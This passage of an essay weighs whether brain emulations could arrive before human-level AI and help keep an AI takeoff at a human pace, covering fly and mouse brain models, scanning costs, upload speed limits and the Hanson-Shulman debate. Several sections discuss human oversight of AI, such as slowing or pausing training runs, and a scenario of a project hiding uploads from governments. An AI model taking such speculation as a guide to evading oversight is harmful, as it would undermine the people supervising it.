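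Research on the fruit fly gives more support to Hanson's view. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole fly brain from its wiring map. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The threshold is the same for every neuron because nobody can measure it cell by cell, as the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука explains in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). Shiu's team set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses on the map, and fitted only one number, which scales all the connections together. The model still got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right.

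For brief reflexes, then, a wiring map and a crude rule can predict a lot. But the simulated neurons don't fire until stimulated, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. The predictions also concerned feeding and grooming, which neuroscientists already understood fairly well.

Models of mammals involve much more guesswork. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections, since nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real-time speed and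 covered about five minutes of brain activity.

Recording activity across a mammal's whole brain may never be practical. Microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain, because the tissue scatters light. Researchers would therefore have to infer from dead tissue how most neurons behaved in life. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and want researchers to practise on small animals, where they can check their inferences.

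### A fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks, cleans itself and eats pieces of banana. The company's chief executive then announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It explains that engineers connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the body touches virtual sugar or dust, software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. After the model runs for 15 milliseconds, the software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk forward". The legs are moved by controllers previously trained to imitate real flies. This movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

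*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that these controllers produce most of the simulated fly's behavior. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulates none of them. A short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk) could replace the brain model, and the video would look much the same.

Some of Eon's advisers objected too. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had advised the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, called for agreed criteria for success.

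It would be useful to scramble the wiring and test whether the behaviour breaks down. Another team ran a similar test on a 2024 model of the fly's visual system and found that the model depended strongly on the real wiring. Nobody has reported such a test for Eon's fly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, including the brain and nerve cord. Engineers may be able to use this map to replace some of the trained controllers.

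Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. But the main American mapping programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Unless somebody maps the rest in time, Eon will have to guess most of the mouse's wiring.

### The missing rules for learning

In 2013, the neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann asked what researchers would need to know beyond the brain's wiring, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. Much of what is still unknown concerns how the brain changes.

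The slower a process in the brain is, the less researchers know about the rules behind it. Signals pass between neurons in milliseconds, and the equations for this have held up through decades of experiments. A busy synapse also becomes stronger or weaker for up to a few seconds, which some models include. Over minutes and hours, synapses change in more lasting ways. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones.

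Most brain models leave out the slower changes. Their builders set the strength of each connection and then hold it fixed. A human emulation built this way would have the memory problem davidad expected. Schons thinks any true emulation must include learning, hormones and some cells other than neurons, and says no existing model has all of these.

To find the slow learning rules, researchers would ideally watch the same synapses for days in a living brain. But the methods that can image every synapse work only on dead tissue, so they give a single snapshot. Researchers can repeatedly stimulate neurons in a dish, but a rule that fits these artificial signals may fail in a working brain. Genes, hormones, stress and sleep also affect learning, and the usual rules omit them.

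The 2026 memo suggests growing neurons of known types, stimulating them in different ways, preserving them and measuring the molecules inside. Each neuron would give only one result, because measuring it destroys it. The memo's rough estimate is $100 million for a million measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows how many would be enough. The work might not have to be repeated for each person, since people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules for how that wiring changes.

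This is a serious problem for Hanson's comparison with porting software, because neuroscientists know only parts of the "language" the brain uses for learning. Hanson expected something like this, and wrote that models which were nearly good enough, but wrong about details such as the hormonal control of emotion, would probably go mad.

### What a human scan would cost, and when it might happen

Scanning has progressed faster. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the software's tracing mistakes would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough.

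Three inventions explain most of the change. Expansion microscopy, the tissue-swelling method in davidad's plan, can now reveal synapses under ordinary light microscopes. The research organisation E11 Bio can label neurons with different combinations of proteins, which makes them easier to tell apart. PATHFINDER, a Google tracing program, cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. Nobody has yet used any of them to map a whole mouse brain.

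For a human brain, the checking would have to be almost entirely automated. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts took more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Even if the work went 80 times faster, it would take nearly two million people a year. Schons reports that many experts expect software to solve this problem soon.

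Estimates of the cost of a first human brain map vary widely. Schons scales up from the mouse to estimate about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one. The memo gives a similar figure for electron microscopes but only about $4 billion for expansion microscopy. The lower figure assumes a machine that does not exist yet. The best current method would need 900,000 microscopes running for a year. Another type of microscope scans 56 times faster, but not sharply enough to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine that speed with the sharper method, they would need about 16,000 microscopes for a year.

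Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years. If that works, the first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the first human emulation in the 2090s at the latest.

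Schons expects the first human emulation, forecast for the late 2040s, to combine data from many brains, so it would not be an upload with a particular person's memories and character. Salamon's plan to choose trustworthy people and copy them would need a further advance, which Schons does not try to date.

Other projects may produce useful brain models without copying anybody. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on it, but notes that questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful.

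### How AI overtook the argument

AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on LessWrong the next month, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in six months. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

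Hanson was right that minds are hard to understand. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of how a model works had proven difficult to find. But developers did not need one to build models. They chose a general design, trained it on enormous amounts of text and other data, and kept whatever worked. Training thus gave them a way to get a mind without understanding it, which Hanson had expected to come from emulation.

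Cheap computing also helped AI more than it helped emulation. Hanson expected powerful computers to be available before any program as good as a brain. Instead, developers used those computers to train AI on text that people had already written. Emulation researchers have no such supply and must collect their data from brain tissue at great expense. The memo puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI.

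AI cannot yet do almost all the mental work people do, so uploads could still come first. Forecasts of how long this will last vary widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The memo forecasts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Hanson's 60 to 90 years is much longer than these.

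Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most, but he still expected a best score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI models had reached 94 per cent by September.

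Erdil's date is late by current standards, but it is still several years before Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation. Someone who accepted Hanson's forecast for AI and Schons's for emulation could expect emulation first, but Hanson does not expect the emulation era until the next century.

Erdil's median also implies a 50 per cent chance that full automation comes after 2040. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 35 per cent chance of reaching 2050 without human-level AI, and a 10 per cent chance that somebody has uploaded a person by then without help from such AI. The chance of both would be 3.5 per cent if the two were independent, but they probably aren't. Researchers already use AI to trace neurons and fit brain models, so emulation would slow if AI stalled, although investors might then move money from AI to brain research.

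Hanson's reason for expecting uploads before human-level AI was sensible in 1994, but it no longer supports that conclusion. If uploads do come first, it will more likely be because something stopped AI development than because copying a brain is easier than building a mind.

### Building uploads with AI's help

Uploads might still arrive soon after human-level AI, because AI could do much of the research. The memo estimates that the research would take at least six months, and more realistically over a year, even with AI far more capable than people. AI could design experiments, write the software and trace the neurons, but three slow physical steps would remain.

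1. **Finding the rules for learning.** Laboratory neurons take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. AI might replace some experiments with simulations of the molecules inside a synapse, but with current methods each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.
2. **Testing on mice.** Scanning destroys the brain, so a project that had failed to measure something important could not go back for it. It would want to emulate at least one mouse successfully before it scanned a person. Even if each attempt took only two months, this would add several months.
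3. **Scanning a person.** Workers or robots would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks, each a cubic millimetre, then swell, stain and image them. The chemistry alone takes several weeks, however much money is available.

The steps mostly have to happen in order. A mouse emulation would reveal little without rough rules for learning, and scanning a person would be reckless before the mouse emulation worked. Factories could build the microscopes for the human scan in the meantime. Finishing that scan in two months instead of a year would take about 96,000 microscopes. At the memo's prices, the parts would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and the world now makes only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year.

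The six-month estimate leaves little time to check whether an emulation stays sane. A test covering one month of an emulated mouse's own time would miss a problem that appears after three. A project that planned to give an emulated person power would have a strong reason to test for longer, and perhaps to try monkeys before people.

A much more capable AI might find a quicker method. According to the memo, this is doubtful because a scan has to collect petabytes of detail from throughout the brain, and no known method can extract that much from a living brain. Schons also expects chemistry and physical handling to limit how much AI can speed up the work.

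A year's delay matters more if the takeoff is short. If AI took ten years to go from human level to far beyond it, uploads could arrive early enough to help manage most of the change, but if it took a few months, they would arrive after the important decisions had been made. Either way, people would be relying on AI to build the uploads. If they wanted uploads because they did not trust AI, they would need a way to check that it had copied people faithfully.

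### Emulation during a halt in AI development

Governments could give emulation more time by stopping AI development, but none has done so. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). Congress has not passed it, and Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

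International agreements are weaker still. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the agreement sets no common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed. The UN Secretary-General has asked countries to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, but the framework would not necessarily include a halt.

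If governments did halt AI, finishing uploads nine days sooner would have at most a 0.9 per cent chance of mattering, by the memo's estimate. The formula behind that figure also covers longer savings. Suppose uploads would take T months to build, earlier research saves Δ of those months, and the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The chance that the saving matters is

V = e<sup>−h(T − Δ)</sup> − e<sup>−hT</sup>, or roughly hΔe<sup>−hT</sup> when Δ is small.

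The first term is the chance that the halt lasts until the earlier finishing date, and the second is the chance that it lasts until the later one. V is largest when h is about 1/T, which means the halt lasts on average about as long as the uploads take to build. V is then roughly Δ/(eT). With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3 months, or nine days, this gives the 0.9 per cent.

| Average length of the halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Chance that saving nine days matters |
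|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

Prolonging the halt would help far more than speeding up the research. If the halt's average length rose from one year to ten, the chance of finishing uploads in time would rise by 53 percentage points.

The result is small mainly because earlier research would save only nine days. If it saved three months, V could reach about 10 per cent, and if it saved six, 25 per cent. The memo argues that savings that large are unlikely, because finding the rules for learning would need AI close to human level, which would soon redo most of what people had done. But it also estimates that a million measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million. People could start growing and measuring those neurons now, and the results would still be useful later. If a million measurements were enough, and researchers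 knew which ones to make, spending that money might save months. Both conditions may well fail, but the possibility makes the nine-day estimate less certain than the formula suggests.

The calculation also assumes that governments wait until AI can do most of the research before halting AI development. If they froze AI at its late-2026 level, people would have to do much more of the work, and even on Schons's optimistic dates the halt would have to last more than twenty years. A halt with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about a one in three chance of lasting 22 years. Governments would also have to decide whether the halt covered brain models, since a partial emulation that learned well could be the kind of AI they were trying to prevent.

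## Would emulated people speed up as computers do?

Even if a halt gave emulation time to arrive first, the hopeful argument would still need its second premise, that uploads speed up along with the computers they run on. Yudkowsky had proposed a joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls over time. Salamon thought that if uploads did speed up with their computers, the law would stop applying to them, which would help them keep track of the AI programs they experimented with.

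Suppose that training an AI takes three months today, and computers then become 1,000 times faster. The same training would take a little over two hours, which leaves a biological human hardly any time to notice a problem. An upload who also became 1,000 times faster would still experience the training as lasting three months. Hanson noted in 1994 that this speedup has a drawback, because computers would seem slower to fast uploads and so be less useful to them.

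The claim holds only if the gains in hardware go into making uploads faster. Let H be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and s the upload's speedup. The upload can then use H/s for each second of subjective time, which stays constant only if s rises as fast as H. If computers improved 1,000-fold and uploads became only five times faster, each upload would have 200 times as much computing power per subjective second. If the joke law lowers the IQ threshold by one point for each doubling of computing power, the threshold would fall by ten points for biological humans and by nearly eight for uploads.

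If emulated people sped up as computers do, that would remove only one source of danger. They could still build more computers, and knowledge would still spread. A published recipe for a dangerous virus, for example, would be just as easy to follow however fast the reader's computer seemed.

### The view from inside and outside

In the earlier example of an upload moving to faster machines, computers doubled in speed every two calendar years, whatever the uploads did. If uploads designed the computers, the doublings might come sooner. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion" and traces it to a 1985 argument by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Both had AI in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for uploads.

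Suppose each doubling takes the designers two subjective years of work, and they move to the new machines as soon as these are ready. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 calendar years.

After ten doublings, the designers run 1,024 times as fast as a biological human. They have worked for 20 subjective years in a day and a half less than four calendar years. Every later doubling that physics allowed would happen within the next two days. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would end the series, but doubts that human thought is anywhere near them.

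The designers, though, still experience two years between generations of machines. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a virtual world in which the inhabitants and their surroundings all speed up together. The inhabitants would notice only if they could see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. People outside would see matter turning into computers for reasons they could not follow. They might record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would keep falling further behind. Uploads could slow down to talk to them, but Hutter expects that intelligent conversation between the two groups would soon become impossible.

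The takeoff in this example is therefore human-paced only for uploads on the newest machines. Biological humans would experience an explosion, as would uploads who could not afford to upgrade, though to a lesser extent. The takeoff can still count as human-paced if the uploads on the newest machines steer it, but everyone else would have to trust them.

The example also assumes that making a faster computer takes only thought. If part of each doubling is instead physical work, such as building a factory, that part takes the same calendar time however fast the designers think. The table shows how long ten doublings would then take if each required two years of work at human speed.

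| Share of work that cannot speed up | Calendar time for ten doublings | Subjective time for ten doublings | Subjective time for the tenth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 20 years | 2 years |
| A quarter | 8 years | 527 years | 258 years |
| All | 20 years | 2,046 years | 1,024 years |

Slow factories would make the takeoff calmer for everyone. If a quarter of the work could not be sped up, outsiders would eventually see computers double in speed about every six months, which is fast but not explosive. The uploads would experience centuries between new machines. That would give them more time to prepare for change than the hopeful argument requires, provided they could stay sane and keep the same aims for that long.

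### Faster uploads or more uploads

Yudkowsky wrote a well-known version of the speed argument as a teenager in 1996 and later dropped it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he says that faster hardware will probably not be a key factor in an intelligence explosion. One reason is that single processors had hardly become faster at running steps in sequence since 2004. Adding processors does not speed up a task in which each step has to wait for the one before.

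Brain emulations can use extra processors better than most software can. Neurons are slow and work in parallel, so an operator could speed up an upload by spreading it over more processors, with fewer neurons on each. Hanson therefore expects the cost of running an upload to rise only in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. If that is right, running one upload ten times as fast would cost about the same as running ten copies.

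The difficulty is that the processors have to keep exchanging data about which neurons have fired. Neuroscientists test how fast computers can do this with a standard model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, which has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) set the current record in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, which also lists the earlier records.

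| Year | Hardware | Speed compared with living tissue |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chips designed for brain simulation | 1 |
| 2022 | Ordinary server processors | 1.9 |
| 2023 | One graphics chip | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 35 boards of rewirable chips | 20 |
| 2026 | Four AI chips with memory beside each processor | 22.7 |

The record rose quickly until 2023, but by only about 11 per cent over the next three years. In those three years, the reported energy needed to deliver one signal to one neuron fell by a factor of 3.6, although the newer figure excludes some equipment counted in the older one. If uploads followed the same pattern, recent progress would have reduced the energy needed to run each copy without making uploads much faster.

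When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight chips instead of four, the speed fell to 15.6 times that of living tissue. Each processor had so few neurons that the chips lost more time communicating than they saved on calculation. Brain modellers hope to reach 100 times, and *Constructive community race* (2025), a review of work on this test, cites a design for a communication system meant to allow it.

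A whole brain might divide among processors more efficiently, because each would have far more to do between messages. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. When they spread a model of fixed size over more machines, it sped up almost in proportion, with 94 per cent efficiency. Extra processors can therefore make a large brain model faster, until communication between them limits its speed.

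Past that point, more hardware means more copies. So if emulation first worked in a world full of idle chips, operators could quickly create many uploads but might not be able to run any of them very fast.

Hutter points out that adding minds doesn't make any of them faster, although a larger society may produce more inventions a year. If the population grew a thousandfold while an upload's speed stayed the same, the upload could struggle to keep up with new technology, much as biological humans would.

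Yudkowsky gives some reason to think the flood would be smaller than you would expect from the numbers. He thinks science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. That may be partly because discoveries build on one another, but he thinks problems with how people organise science are a more likely explanation. He also cites a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, though Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov could read the team's discussions. In both examples, people had to explain their ideas to one another in words. Copies of one trained upload would at least start with the same skills, so they might work together better than a crowd of strangers.

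### Why today's chips might allow only fivefold speed

A computer simulates a brain in small time steps, working out the state of every neuron at each step. The 2026 memo assumes that each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain time and that all 20,000 chips have to finish one step before any begins the next. The chips then have to finish each step within 100 microseconds to run an upload at human speed, and within 100/N microseconds to run it N times as fast.

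With 4.3 million neurons on each chip, the neuron calculations take about 11 microseconds. The table shows how much of each step remains for updating synapses and exchanging messages. The last column shows an illustrative case in which an operator spreads the same upload over five times as many chips, cutting the neuron calculations to 2.2 microseconds.

| Speedup | Time for each step | Left over with 20,000 chips | Left over with 100,000 chips |
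|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 | 98 |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | None | 8 |
| 20 | 5 microseconds | None | 3 |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | None | None |

The memo's limit of about five times human speed is therefore partly financial. With 100,000 chips, an upload might run at 20 times human speed, and each subjective hour would cost only a quarter more than at five times. But the chips would have to complete each step of the simulation, including updating synapses and exchanging messages, in less than 3 microseconds. Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a single hop between machines, and a message crossing a large computer may need several hops. At 100 times human speed, even one hop would take longer than the whole step.

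The memo may be too strict about timing. Signals in a real brain take time to travel, so a simulated message can arrive after the next step begins, as long as it arrives before the real signal would have. In the simulation that Feng and colleagues describe, messages had an average of 76 steps to arrive, although some had only one. An operator could put closely linked neurons on the same chip and let messages between distant ones take longer. This could raise the limit, but how far depends on how many of the brain's fastest connections would still have to cross between chips.

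The whole-brain simulation at Fudan University shows how far practice is behind these calculations. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired about seven times a second. At 30 firings a second, with more signals to deliver, it took 119 seconds, which is the source of the figure of 1/120 of real time. The simulation used one-millisecond time steps, ten times as long as the memo's, and left out learning and the time signals take to travel.

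Even the better of these simulations would have to run 325 times faster to reach five times human speed, a figure calculated for a machine that nobody has built. Part of the gap is due to older hardware, since each chip had only a fifth as much memory as an H100. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the same model, attributes the slowness to moving data rather than to arithmetic. It adds that no technology then available could simulate nearly a whole human brain faster than real time.

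If the memo is right about memory, operators would have good reason to run uploads as fast as the machine allows. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an upload running twice as fast needs twice as much processing power but about the same amount of memory. The memo's 20,000 chips are needed mainly to store the state of the synapses, so slowing the upload down would free very few chips. An operator with more chips to spare would first run each upload at about five times human speed, then choose between a costly further speedup and another copy.

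### Hanson's much faster uploads

Hanson's typical upload runs at 1,000 times human speed on hardware designed for emulation, not on today's chips. His 1994 essay describes an upload 7 millimetres tall, with a brain made of mechanical computers whose parts are a few atoms across. Nobody knows how to build such computers. Hanson calculated that the upload would use about 16 watts. By his estimate of the computing power a brain needs, its brain would do the work of about 3,900 H100 chips, which are much slower at simulating brains than at running AI models.

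Existing chips give some idea of what specialised hardware could do. The ones that Schöfmann and colleagues used are fast because each processor keeps its data in a small memory right beside it, but designers who use this kind of memory for speed need more chips. Four was the smallest number that could hold 300 million synapses. At that density, the 170 trillion synapses in a human brain would fill about 2.3 million chips, over a hundred times the memo's figure.

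Uploads also could not use the shortcut that Feng and colleagues use to save memory. Instead of storing every synapse, their software regenerates synapses from a formula when it needs them. This works because the model's detailed wiring is partly random. An upload's wiring holds a particular person's memories, so a computer would have to store it.

The speed of light also limits the speedup, but only at speeds far above human pace. Light travels about 30 kilometres in 0.1 milliseconds, the length of one step at human speed. If a signal had to cross the whole machine within one step, the machine could be at most 30 metres wide at 1,000 times human speed and 3 centimetres wide at a million times. Messages between distant parts of the brain can take longer than one step, so the real limits are looser. A thousandfold speedup is therefore physically possible, but it would need fast memory much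 denser than today's and a far better way of moving data between processors.

Engineers might eventually build chips that run uploads much faster, and AI might help them do it sooner. But if only a very capable AI could design those chips, that AI would exist before the faster uploads did. For uploads on hardware like today's, the best estimate is a few times human speed, and 20 times would be a good result.

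### What would not speed up

Uploads could control how fast they and their virtual surroundings run, but not the speed of anything else. The table shows how long some ordinary delays would feel to them. The protein order in the table is based on laboratories that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2013, some of which promised delivery within 72 hours.

| Delay | Calendar time | At five times human speed | At 1,000 times |
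|---|---|---|---|
| A biological colleague thinks about a question | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 17 hours |
| The colleague sleeps | 8 hours | 40 hours | 11 months |
| A laboratory makes a protein to order | 3 days | 15 days | 8 years |
| A government responds to a warning | 1 month | 5 months | 83 years |
| Neurons mature in a dish | 2 months | 10 months | 167 years |

These waits would be a nuisance to an upload running at five times human speed, and one running at 1,000 times could forget why it had asked a question by the time the answer came. Hanson expected the first uploads not to find great speed worth its cost while so much around them ran at a human pace. As uploads came to dominate whole trades, they could agree on a faster pace and adopt tools to match.

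Faster thinking would speed up some kinds of research more than others. Theoretical mathematicians can work almost as fast as they can think. But if astronomers thought twice as fast, Yudkowsky writes, they would probably just be twice as frustrated about waiting for a telescope. He adds that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that in most fields the researchers' thinking is slower than their equipment. With fast uploads, the equipment would become the slow part. Investors would then have a strong reason to pay for faster instruments, though building them would still take time.

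Thinking faster than the world changes also has a drawback. Hutter likens a mind that speeds up alone to one whose surroundings slow down. It can think more carefully about each piece of news, but it gets less news for each hour of thought. A fast upload watching a foreign government might spend subjective years analysing a single speech. Its conclusions would be better reasoned than a biological analyst's but based on no more evidence.

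Messages between uploads would seem slow too. Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the greatest distance at which uploads running at 1,000 times human speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light takes about 0.1 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, which they would experience as a tenth of a second. If they were 5,000 kilometres apart, they would wait at least half a subjective minute for each reply. At five times human speed, the wait over that distance would feel like a sixth of a second, and they could talk almost normally.

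Biological humans would have the most trouble keeping up. If the fastest uploads lived through 83 years while a government prepared its reply, any arrangement that depended on human approval would either slow the uploads down or gradually stop constraining them. If the uploads ran at five times human speed, a government might still supervise them by reacting in days instead of weeks.

### What AI would gain from the same hardware

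Uploads could speed up as fast as their computers and still fall behind AI, because AI built from scratch can use new hardware in more ways than an upload can.

Some of the difference is in the chips. An H100 has special circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers, which perform most of the calculations when it runs an AI model. According to the memo, brain simulations cannot use these circuits. Without them, the chip performs about 67 trillion operations a second instead of roughly 1,000 trillion, so an upload gets about a fifteenth of the benefit. If chipmakers keep concentrating on these circuits, each new generation of chips will improve AI more than uploads.

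AI developers can also use extra chips to train a larger model, which may think better as well as faster. An upload's design is fixed, so extra chips can make it faster, up to a limit, or run more copies of it, but cannot make it more intelligent. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, and gives an example in which each generation of machines is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, such an AI would be about 2.6 times as intelligent as when it began, on whatever scale one used, while an upload that had kept up in speed would be no more intelligent than before. Editing the upload's brain might make it more intelligent, but would put at risk the human motives that made uploads attractive.

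AI can also improve without new hardware. Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips, and expects an AI to spread onto existing computers instead of waiting for new ones to be made. A better algorithm for training AI does not speed up an upload. The uploads would therefore see AI become more capable with each subjective year, even if their computers never seemed any faster, and the joke law would apply to them again.

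Intelligence may have a ceiling. Hutter says that minds at the ceiling would differ only in speed and knowledge. If human intelligence were close to it, people could follow anything an AI did by watching a slow enough replay. Hutter thinks we are probably not that close.

Uploads would still be better placed than biological humans to supervise AI. In the earlier example, a training run takes just over two hours on the faster computers. Uploads running at five times human speed would experience that as about 11 hours, long enough to notice some problems and stop the run. They could also slow the AI by giving it fewer chips, or pause it while they studied what it had done. Running the AI at a thousandth of full speed would give them as much time to supervise it as speeding themselves up a thousandfold.

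A project that controlled all the world's advanced AI could therefore keep the takeoff at a human pace without very fast uploads. Biological humans with the same control could do much of this without any uploads. But if a rival ran its AI at full speed, the project would have to run its own AI faster or risk falling behind.

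## How far ahead could the first emulation project get?

A rival can put that kind of pressure on the leading project only if it is close behind. In November 2008, Hanson and Shulman argued about how far ahead the first successful emulation project would be. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts and many of the comments. Hanson expected a lead of about a year, which rivals could close. Shulman thought the leader could use its first uploads to widen its lead over everyone else. Neither had data on emulation projects, so both reasoned from economics and other technologies.

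### Why Hanson expected rivals to keep up

Hanson argued that a trillion-dollar attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success might be a good bet for society, but that nobody could persuade a group with that much money to make it. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from those failures.

Eventually one project would produce an upload that was clearly sane and cooperative, and investors would pour money into its competitors. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected most competitors to be using a similar method already. Because they could copy the leader without starting again, he doubted that it could be much more than a year ahead.

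The first upload would probably be too expensive to sell. The leader would look for shortcuts to lower the cost, check after each one that the upload was still sane, and start selling when an upload cost less than some group of skilled workers. Sales might take months or years to grow, because regulators would have to approve uploads and employers reorganise around them. Selling would also leak information. Different projects might be the first to emulate somebody, the first to sell uploads, and the first to make them really cheap. Hanson thought a leading country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but he did not expect anyone to take it over.

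Hanson supported this with the story of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without dominating anything. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that good tools need, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky objected that a computer mouse is a poor guide to what better brains could do. Engelbart also had to hire every engineer he wanted, whereas an emulation project could copy the ones it had.

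### The leader's supply of engineers

Shulman based his reply on that difference. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), posted the same day, he supposes that a billion-dollar project employs thousands of scientists and engineers. Once the project can run an upload of one of them for less than it costs to hire another, it no longer needs to recruit, and only hardware limits the size of its staff. It can also run one copy at high speed while the copy learns a new subject, then duplicate the trained copy.

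A government could give the project a large share of the country's server farms, which Shulman thought would be enough to run many millions of copies. A private firm would have to hide its work from governments that might take it over. It could sell music, games and books online without saying who made them, or secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms.

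Hanson called the argument a basic economic confusion. Suppose an upload costs $20 an hour to run and customers would pay $200 an hour for its work. If the leader uses that upload for research, it pays the $20 and gives up $180 of profit, so the research costs it $200 an hour. A rival can hire a human engineer for the same price. James Miller added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow all the money it needed.

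This works for the first few copies, but not for a million. There aren't a million experienced emulation engineers for a rival to hire, however much it borrowed. The leader also couldn't sell a million copies' work at $200 an hour, because by Hanson's own account of the labour market, pay would fall towards the cost of running an upload. The leader's research would then cost it little more than $20 an hour. Rivals could hire those cheap copies too, but only if the leader offered them for sale. Shulman thought it would have good reason to wait, since selling uploads would risk revealing how to make them.

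They also disagreed about how long such a secret would last. Shulman pointed out that companies often keep technical secrets for months and armies have kept some for much longer. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but kept its secrets from Nazi Germany more successfully. These examples suggest that a lead of several months is realistic and that its length would depend partly on the staff's loyalty.

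### What ten times the hardware would do

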